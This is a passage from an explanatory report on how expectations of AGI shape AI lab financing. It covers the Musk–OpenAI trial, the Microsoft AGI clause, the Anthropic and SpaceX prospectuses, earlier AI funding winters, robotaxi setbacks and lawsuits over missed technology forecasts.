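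Open-sourcing came up mainly as evidence of what Musk knew and when. Savitt showed him emails in which the other founders discussed closing the technology or making money from it, and asked why he hadn't sued earlier. Musk said Altman and others had reassured him, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. Sarah Eddy, another OpenAI lawyer, said in her closing argument that the company had publicly removed the open-source aim from its certificate of incorporation to avoid speeding up its competitors. She added that Musk would have made xAI an open-source nonprofit if he really thought AGI required one.

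KTVU's *Live updates* dates the change to the certificate to 2022, but Not for Private Gain's letter cites amended articles that OpenAI filed in April 2020. The date matters because Musk had limited time to sue, and if OpenAI publicly dropped the aim in 2020, he would have a harder time saying he couldn't have known.

Musk had filed the case in August 2024, and the law allowed him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates as August 5, 2021, for the first claim, August 5, 2022, for the second and November 14, 2021, for the third. OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred before those dates. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, Musk told the court that he went through three phases, from excitement to doubt, and decided only in late 2022 that the others were "betraying their promise." Because late 2022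 was after all three cut-off dates, his claims would have been on time if jurors had accepted that he had no good reason to realize this sooner.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both the charitable-trust and the unjust-enrichment claims too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the charitable-trust claim (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*, 2026).

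Jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). A claim filed too late fails even if it is true, so they didn't need to decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether anyone had profited unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also didn't consider OpenAI's defense that Musk himself had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival project. OpenAI won, but no court has ruled that its restructuring was proper.

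Musk said he would appeal and called the result a "calendar technicality," according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to depend on when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have understood that OpenAI had changed, which would again leave the larger question open. They think the case exposes a problem with relying on private individuals to police charities. An attorney general has no rival company and can sue without having donated, but must find the time and the will to take on one of the state's most valuable employers.

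### Anthropic, xAI and Ai2

Anthropic avoided OpenAI's conversion problem by starting as a company. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it had no charitable assets to transfer. It could offer investors shares from the beginning and has raised far more than a charity probably could have.

Anthropic's structure weakens OpenAI's claim that investors at this scale need a conventional structure, because a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of Anthropic's directors. But if the trust's members tried to overrule management on an issue important to employees and investors, they would face much the same pressure as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Anthropic's public benefit purpose also doesn't oblige it to release its models' weights.

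Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023, also as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no charitable assets, so it didn't have to negotiate with an attorney general first. A benefit purpose offers little protection if the founder who adopted it can also drop it. The status also seems to have had little to do with openness at xAI, which released the weights of Grok-1 before dropping it and those of Grok 2.5 afterwards.

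Ai2, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, has remained a nonprofit and still releases its OLMo models in full. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its work on open models for science. That is slightly more than the total OpenAI says it raised in cash donations, but tiny by the standards of frontier labs. OLMo is much less capable than the best closed models.

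Ai2 has kept its promises about openness partly because it hasn't committed to building AGI first. It still depends on its funders, including Nvidia, which has its own reasons to want more open models. But Ai2 has no shareholders whose returns depend on keeping a model private. Its experience supports OpenAI's claim that donations and grants don't pay for a frontier lab, and the critics' reply that a lab can serve the public without being a frontier lab.

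## How expectations of AGI are built into the financing of AI labs

Investors in a frontier lab pay now for profits they expect years later, so the price of a share depends on what they think the technology will do and when. A few contracts have mentioned AGI, but expectations of AGI more often affect share prices or how many years of computing a lab agrees to buy.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

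For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment and said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies," which left AGI out of the deal. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the wording from that announcement to the clause's apparent end.

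The clause suited the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI, because it kept investors from owning a technology meant to benefit everyone. But it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare that it had built AGI, which would free it from its biggest licence, and gave Microsoft a reason to want that declaration as late as possible. The Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work," but doesn't specify how to count the work or who should judge.

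In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI, according to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the largest total profit that its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until the technology could repay it in full. The test had more to do with commercial success than with intelligence, so a system that outperformed every scientist could fail if competition kept its price low. The companies could also have disagreed about whether a system had passed, because the test concerned the profits it could make rather than those it had already made.

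| Date | What AGI would change | How the companies would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence covers only "pre-AGI" technology | No test in the announcement; the Charter defines AGI |
| 2023 | Microsoft loses its rights | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, and its access to research methods if AGI comes before the end of 2030 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it |
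| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | No test |

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 introduced the expert panel. This took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from OpenAI, which had the most to gain from an early declaration. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it remained the same, but two months later they replaced most of the arrangement with fixed dates. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products now lasts through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress."

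Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agree. They are probably right, but the companies published only a summary, which doesn't mention Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the 2025 terms, that access would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

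The change reversed Microsoft's interest in when OpenAI builds AGI. Under the old clause, Microsoft kept its rights for longer if AGI was delayed. Now the licence ends in 2032 however fast the technology improves, so if OpenAI builds AGI in 2033, Microsoft will have to negotiate for it. OpenAI can now tell future shareholders how long its payments to Microsoft will last without predicting when it will build AGI.

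### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion to follow. Two days before the announcement, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the later payment could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people involved, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Sharma, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*).

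GeekWire read the securities filings that followed and confirmed half of the report. Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, but it must do so after either of two events. The first is an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The second is a "Mandatory Funding Event," after which Amazon would have five business days to buy the remaining shares. The companies blacked out the definition of this event, so it could be AGI, a revenue target or something else.

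Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That rules out another clause like Microsoft's, in which AGI ended an investor's rights. It doesn't clearly rule out a deal in which AGI triggers a payment, though GeekWire took him to mean that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause.

OpenAI may well collect Amazon's money without anyone having to decide whether it has built AGI. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm. Amazon's deadline to pay is four weeks after OpenAI notifies it of such a filing or five business days after OpenAI makes its prospectus public, whichever is later.

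Delay could cost OpenAI $35 billion, because Amazon's obligation to invest that money expires on December 31, 2028 if OpenAI has neither gone public nor reached the secret milestone by then. The obligation also ends if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends. On the same day as the investment, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, so Amazon can expect to receive much more from OpenAI than it will have invested.

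### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and sold its first public shares in November. In the prospectus, it told investors that it aimed to "bring forth an age of miracles" and that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

Anthropic's expectations about future AI are part of its business plan. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the plan, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A week later Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). On November 10 it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Investors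 were therefore buying shares partly on a forecast that only Anthropic could check against its private research.

Anthropic's sales have grown fast enough to make such forecasts easier to believe. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. The net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months is a poor measure of the business, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that reflected the rising value of notes convertible into shares. The operating loss, a better measure, was $693 million.

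The third quarter better shows the cost of misjudging demand. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. Anthropic admits that it underestimated how much computing it would need.

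To avoid this, a lab can commit to buying computing years ahead, but then it has to pay even if customers don't come. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo, up from the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz had counted a week earlier. Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their own use quickly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that missing one obligation could put Anthropic in default on others and force it to repay debts early. Anthropic has therefore committed to payments on fixed dates based on a forecast of what AI will be able to do and how much of it people will buy.

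Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic was. Mills calls its warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and says it treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering matters. The disagreement depends largely on what the warnings are compared with. Hardly any other company has told shareholders that its product could threaten humanity. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and "could pose" is much weaker than that. Companies also list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders who later lose money, so a long list of warnings isn't a forecast that any of them will come true.

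Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders would lose their investment but could not lose more than that, and people who never owned shares would bear much of the damage. The share price can therefore reflect most of the expected benefit to Anthropic from powerful AI but only a small part of the expected harm.

PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate, to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. It would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter and estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less if the margin fell below 35%. Price competition from free models could therefore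 sharply reduce the valuation even if the technology arrived on time.

In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The company was selling 97% of them itself, so nearly all the money would fund its own spending rather than go to earlier investors cashing out. If PitchBook's revenue requirement rises in proportion to the valuation, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing would require roughly $535 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030. In *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, Landymore (2026) quotes David Yoffie, a professor at Harvard Business School, as saying that expectations of continued rapid growth "will be off the charts." The shares fell 12% in one day later that week, amid a wider sell-off in technology stocks.

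### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It told investors that its products could address a market worth $28.5 trillion. AI accounted for $26.5 trillion of that, or 93%, and most of the AI share was software for businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

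The $26.5 trillion figure is a "total addressable market," which Oman Observer explains is the most a company could earn if it captured an entire market, not a revenue forecast or a valuation. Landymore nevertheless treats it as sales that SpaceX predicted it might make. SpaceX cautioned investors "not to place undue reliance" on such estimates in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Even so, a company chooses which market to measure, and to reach $26.5 trillion, SpaceX had to assume that AI could do a very large part of the world's paid work. That assumption is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

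SpaceX's AI business was tiny by comparison. The unit containing xAI and the social network X brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the AI segment's loss for that quarter at $2.5 billion, after a loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. AI also accounted for $7.72 billion of the quarter's $10.1 billion in capital expenditure. The profits came from Starlink, the satellite internet service, which made $4.4 billion in 2025.

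Landymore reports that Musk promised investors SpaceX would be making $1 trillion a year in revenue before the end of the decade, which is a bolder and more testable figure than the prospectus gave. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, so it would have to more than double every year for five years.

Anthropic and SpaceX relied on expectations to different degrees. Anthropic had $33 billion of revenue in nine months, almost all of it from AI, and its investors had to believe that its growth would continue. SpaceX's investors were buying a profitable satellite business and an AI business that had barely started. If advanced AI arrived three years late, Anthropic would still have a large business selling today's models, but its bills would be much larger.

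### What a delay costs

The later a payoff arrives, the less it is worth to investors today, because they could have invested the money elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose a project will pay 1,000 in five years, and equally risky investments return 15% a year. Dividing the payoff by 1.15 for each year of waiting gives its present value, which is 1,000 / 1.15^5, or 497. If the payoff comes in year 8 instead, its present value is 1,000 / 1.15^8, or 327, which is 34% less.

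Most projects also cost money to keep going. Suppose this one costs 50 at the end of each year until it pays off. The three extra years then raise the total cost as well as shrinking the payoff.

| Illustrative example, in today's value | Payoff in year 5 | Payoff in year 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of 1,000 | 497 | 327 | −34% |
| Costs of 50 a year | 168 | 224 | +34% |
| Net value | 330 | 103 | −69% |

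A three-year delay removes more than two-thirds of the project's value, even though the technology works and earns exactly what the investors expected. A delay of about five years would reduce the net value to zero.

Unlike the lab in the example, real labs earn money before the payoff, which softens the effect of a delay. But a delay can hurt them more, because their costs tend to rise each year and a rival may take part of the payoff while they are late. The effect also depends on the discount rate. At 8% a year, the same delay would reduce the net value by about 47%.

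A late project may still be worth finishing. Suppose that after five years the investors have spent their 250 and learn that the payoff is still three years away. From that point, the payoff is worth 658 and the remaining costs 114, so anyone who funds the last three years can expect a good return. The early investors have done much worse than they hoped, but they are still better off continuing. This assumes that investors believe the new date, which is harder after the lab has missed the first one.

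### When the next investor may not come

*Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, explains why a project worth finishing can still run out of money. New ventures usually raise money in several rounds, and each round's investors depend on others to fund the next. They may refuse to fund a project they consider sound if they think the next investors may not come. Those next investors face the same problem with the round after theirs, so fear that funding will stop can help cause it to stop. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk, which is separate from the risk that the technology fails.

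A hypothetical lab needs 100 in funding now and another 100 next year. Its method has a one in two chance of working, and everyone will know in a year whether it does. If the method works and the lab gets the second 100, the lab will be worth 500. Otherwise, it will be worth nothing.

If the second round is guaranteed, this is a good project. The first investors spend 100. The method works half the time, and when it does, new investors put in 100 for a fifth of the company, which leaves the first investors with shares worth 400. Their expected return is therefore 200. But if they think there is only a 40% chance that anyone will provide the second round, even when the method works, their expected return falls to 80 and they won't invest. They need that chance to be at least 50%.

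The lab could protect itself by raising the whole 200 at the start, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that investors would then lose the option to stop when the news is bad. In the example, staged funding has an expected profit of 100 if the second round is certain, compared with only 50 if the lab takes 200 at the start and spends it all whatever happens. A safer project would lose much less by raising everything at the start, since its investors would nearly always have paid for the second stage anyway. Financing risk therefore does the most harm to the most innovative projects, where the freedom to stop is most valuable. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that some very new technologies may get through their early years only in "hot" markets, when investors are unusually willing to invest.

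AI labs have both raised money in stages and built up reserves. OpenAI took much of its early 2026 funding in stages, including Amazon's $35 billion. SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to pay it $30 billion in three instalments over the year. Anthropic built up a reserve, and Mowshowitz calculates that before the listing it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It could therefore survive a period when nobody wanted to invest in AI, perhaps for years at its current operating losses.

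But the reserve offers less protection against the computing bills. Together with the $81 billion from the listing, it would cover less than a quarter of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to pay. Customers or new investors will have to provide the rest. Staged funding is valuable because it leaves the freedom to stop. The minimum payments take away some of that freedom, because Anthropic must keep paying even if it learns that its next models are disappointing.

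The model applies less well to the large technology companies that pay for most data centers, because they don't need to persuade a new investor every year. Financing risk is greatest for companies whose only business is AI.

### How much revenue the spending requires

Several analysts have estimated how much AI would need to earn to justify the cost of the data centers. In October 2026, Bernstein and Cummings reported on a comparison of these estimates by Callum Williams of The Economist. The estimates ranged from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in additional AI revenue a year by 2030, which is five to six times what companies make from AI now. Bernstein and Cummings themselves estimate that the biggest builders of data centers need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years.

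These estimates depend on assumptions about discount rates, taxes, revenue growth and how long the equipment lasts. Equipment life can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the four big cloud companies spend $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, the top of their expected range, and want a 10% return. That spending has to earn about $195 billion a year if everything they buy lasts five years, and about $298 billion a year if it lasts three. They would also have to cover electricity, staff and taxes. Buildings last much longer than chips, so the true figure depends on the mix.

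The comparison with present revenue is even less certain. If $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion is five to six times today's level, AI revenue must already be around $500 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together were making roughly $120 billion a year in the autumn, so the larger figure must include a lot of other business. Bernstein and Cummings say it rests on "the most general possible assumptions." A broad count could also count the same money twice, once when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays Google for computing.

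Even so, independent analysts arrived at fairly similar totals, which suggests that the required growth is very large. Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profit eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline." His objection would be much weaker if AI could soon do most of the work people are now paid for, since employers spend far more than $3 trillion a year on wages. Investors who expect AGI by 2030 and those who expect it in 2045 can therefore agree about today's revenue but disagree about whether the data centers are a good investment.

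Bernstein and Cummings also consider the labs' losses a sign of a bubble. In 2025 Anthropic lost at least $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI at least $1.60. This rate of loss was more than twice Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI lost about three-quarters as much in one year as Uber did in eight.

For Anthropic, those figures are out of date. Its operating losses in the first nine months of 2026 were about 4% of revenue, because sales grew much faster than costs. Uber and Amazon took years to make a similar improvement. Still, Anthropic told investors to expect higher costs and continued losses, and most of the computing capacity it has promised to buy has yet to be delivered.

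## What happened to funding after earlier technologies missed their promises

Governments cut their spending on AI twice in the twentieth century after researchers had promised more than they delivered. Shares in fuel-cell companies collapsed after 2000, and several builders of the world's fiber-optic network went bankrupt soon afterwards. More recently, carmakers closed self-driving projects that were years behind schedule. But broken promises only partly explain what happened to funding, because budgets, wars and cheaper computers also affected these technologies.

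### Britain and the Lighthill report

In 1958 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By the early 1970s the chess deadline had passed, but the deadline for Simon's broader prediction was still more than a decade away.

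Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's AI research, worried that the work wasn't delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess it. In *Lighthill 1973 Report*, he accepted that practical automation and computer models of the brain were worthwhile, but not the attempt to connect them by building general-purpose robots. He found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in *NLP Meets the World*, 2025). His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion." A program with ten choices at each step must consider a thousand sequences after three steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that solves a toy puzzle may be useless for a real problem.

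The council withdrew its support from AI at all but a few universities. Missed promises were a large part of the reason, but there were also problems at Edinburgh, one of the two main centers. Edinburgh was pressing the council to buy an expensive American computer, and its researchers were quarrelling so badly that the university considered moving one group to a new department. The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), found that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report at the start.

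Large-scale funding returned ten years later, when the British government and industry committed £350 million to the Alvey program for advanced computing. AI researchers still hadn't met their old promises, but the government was responding to Japan, which had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) credits Alvey with creating a large community of researchers, but the program's official evaluation was downbeat, partly because the leading British companies involved were still losing ground.

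### The American cuts of the 1970s

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, attributes the first "AI winter" in both countries to critical government reviews in 1973. But the American cuts had begun earlier. The main American funder was the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, whose total budget, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. In 1970, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the department from funding basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the rule the next year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

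*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, demanded practical results from AI researchers. Basic research fell from about 60% of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s to 42% in 1980. Heilmeier made one cut directly because speech-recognition researchers missed their benchmarks. Most other changes reflected the new demand for military usefulness, which also affected projects that had broken no promises.

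The damage may have lasted longer than the cuts. *NLP Meets the World* summarizes an argument by the computer scientist James Hendler, who lists the loss of American funding in the 1970s among three conditions that led to the next AI winter, in the 1980s. If he is right, cutting funding because progress is slow can also slow progress a decade later.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in October 1983. *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out the agency's aim of creating a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" and promised three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. DARPA spent just over $1 billion over about ten years.

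Researchers were already nervous in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on what might go wrong, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, the self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every start-up went bankrupt and nobody could get money for AI. He thought this was unlikely. His Yale colleague Roger Schank feared that large companies would hire badly trained AI teams, get little from them and complain to the Defense Department.

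John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University argued that people who expected too much of an AI system would simply become better informed, and would keep paying as long as some systems were useful. Ron Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, expected some AI companies to fail but thought the government would continue its support.

DARPA's budgets show who was closest. Roland and Shiman wrote their history under a DARPA contract that ended early, and they were free to criticize the program. Their figures separate three kinds of cut:

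| Period | What DARPA cut | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Strategic Computing got $68.2 million, 28% less than planned | DARPA moved some research to the new missile-defense program |
| January–July 1986 | The computing offices' total fell from $244.5 million to $169.4 million, or 31% | Congress ordered cuts to reduce the deficit |
| 1987–1989 | AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million, or at least 34% | A new director doubted that the research was promising |

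The 1986 cuts had little to do with AI's performance. Within Strategic Computing, AI lost about 8% of its budget that year, while the program for new computer designs lost more than a third. But deficit reduction doesn't explain why the computing offices took 62% of the cuts to DARPA's technical offices. DARPA's leaders were more interested in weapons, and some were already sceptical about Strategic Computing.

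The 1987–1989 cuts are the best evidence that funders penalized disappointing results. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in September 1987, thought AI's methods worked only on narrow problems and wouldn't scale. When Carnegie Mellon researchers showed him three years of measured progress, he replied that he saw no new ideas. He ended the self-driving vehicle project, although the vehicle had passed its obstacle-avoidance tests in 1987. But he gave more money to speech recognition, whose researchers were developing standard tests of progress, and to Carnegie Mellon's own experimental vehicle.

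Schwartz therefore objected mainly because he couldn't see how more money would help AI, and less because AI was late. Much of the money he saved went to parallel computers, which use many processors at once. Strategic Computing as a whole received its largest annual budget, $132 million, in 1988. Ohlander was right about the program, but his own field, AI, lost money while other areas of computer science gained it.

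John McDermott was partly right too. The Navy kept using a planning system that did in 90 minutes what had taken its staff about 15 hours. But the Navy's satisfaction didn't protect AI researchers from Schwartz, who controlled the budget and wasn't a customer.

### Lisp machines and expert systems

Private investors lost money for different reasons. In the early 1980s, companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language for AI. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. These companies would have been in trouble even if AI had met expectations, because their customers no longer needed special hardware.

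Expert systems were programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. DARPA paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general version that developers could adapt to any subject. Neither succeeded. Teknowledge's product was late and hard to sell, and the company closed its research division when DARPA's money ran out. It merged with another company in 1989 and left the stock market four years later. IntelliCorp went back to building systems for individual customers.

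With expert systems, the missed promise mattered more, since investors had paid for a general product and got a consulting business. Cheaper computers also played a part. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's investors, wanted its expert systems written in C, which ran on ordinary machines. Some demand for the software remained, but too little to support all the companies that had expected to sell it.

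Researchers continued their work, often under other names, as in the worst case that Drew McDermott had described but thought unlikely. AI didn't attract private investment on a larger scale under its own name until the 2010s, when neural networks began to outperform older methods at recognizing images and speech. Most of those who funded expert systems in 1985 got nothing from that recovery, because other companies had built the new technology.

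### Self-driving cars

Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was the boldest of many. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel for ride services by 2021. General Motors (GM) planned to start a robotaxi service in 2019. In 2018 Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, which Waymo said could provide a million trips a day.

Ford pledged $1 billion to the self-driving start-up Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later contributed $2.6 billion in cash and assets. The two companies closed Argo in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its spending to driver-assistance features, which it could sell sooner. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off. Ford also said Argo had failed to attract new investors, the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe.

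GM kept funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, for longer. It bought Cruise in 2016 and told investors in 2021 that the business could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had hit her, and California suspended the company's permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise was years late, but the accident and its aftermath did more immediate damage than the missed date. By 2024 a competitor had also shown that the technology could work.

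That competitor was Waymo, which had missed its own targets by a wide margin. Morgan Stanley valued it at $175 billion in 2018 and $105 billion in 2019. When Waymo took its first outside investment in 2020, investors reportedly valued it at only about $30 billion. It still raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, the second time at a valuation of $126 billion, and Alphabet could have supported it without outside investors. By February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 rides a week, or 57,000 a day, less than 6% of the daily number it had talked about in 2018.

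The three companies had similar goals and all missed their dates, but their funding went in opposite directions. Alphabet had a very profitable advertising business and little else in transport to spend the money on. Ford and GM also had to pay for new electric cars, and could move their engineers to products that would sell within a year or two. The owners' other options for their money and engineers therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the delay.

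### When a missed date becomes a false statement

Investors who lose money when a technology arrives late may sue, but in the United States they have to prove more than that a forecast was wrong. In a typical securities-fraud case, shareholders must show that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it, and that the speaker meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless.

Tesla shareholders sued over statements about self-driving made from 2019 to 2023 in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*. A district judge dismissed their complaint in 2024 but let them revise it (Stempel, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises*). The revised complaint failed too, and three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld its dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

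The judges treated three kinds of statement separately:

- **Safety:** They read Musk as claiming that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it, not that the car drove more safely than a person. Tesla had told drivers to stay fully attentive.
- **Capability:** Musk had called the system "capable of zero intervention drives." The judges didn't take this to mean that it was already fully autonomous, since he had also said he still needed to intervene.
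- **Timelines:** At least four of the eight statements were clearly opinions, and the shareholders hadn't shown that Musk didn't believe them. Tesla had told California's regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement."

Tesla's warnings to investors that the technology might take longer than planned also helped its defense, as did the circumstances of Musk's share sales. The shareholders said he had made about $39.4 billion from the sales, but the judges noted that he sold after the bad news had come out and needed cash to buy Twitter.

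The decision doesn't bind later courts, though it shows how hard these cases are to win. The judges refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). Tesla was already facing a newer investor suit about its self-driving claims. *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026) reported in April that the company had asked the court to dismiss the newer suit as "nearly identical."

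Tesla had won a similar case over its forecast that it would build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. It missed that target badly, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that the law protects such goals if the company gives investors meaningful warnings (Davis Polk, 2021).

*Tucker v. Apple*, which shareholders filed in June 2025, depends more on what the company had already built. In June 2024 Apple presented a more capable, AI-based version of its assistant Siri, and in March 2025 it postponed the main features. The shareholders allege that Apple had no working prototype when it announced them and couldn't reasonably have believed they would be ready for that year's iPhone. If they could prove this, Apple would have a weaker defense than Tesla, because whether a prototype exists is a fact about the present. In *Omnicare* (2015), the case on which the Tesla judges relied, the US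 Supreme Court held that an opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that contradict what investors would assume it was based on.

Nikola, a truck company founded by Trevor Milton, published a video of a truck that seemed to drive under its own power but was rolling down a hill. A jury convicted Milton of fraud in 2022, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

Customers can have a better chance in court than shareholders, since a buyer may be able to show that an advertisement was misleading without proving that the company intended fraud. Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk’s Autopilot Marketing* (2024) noted that Tesla owners were pursuing their own case when the shareholders lost theirs. Companies also have less protection in an initial public offering, because the legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply and people who bought shares on the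 basis of a false prospectus usually don't have to prove intent. Those rules apply to what Anthropic and SpaceX told investors in their offerings, although a sincere and fairly presented opinion could still be lawful.

### Fuel cells after the hype

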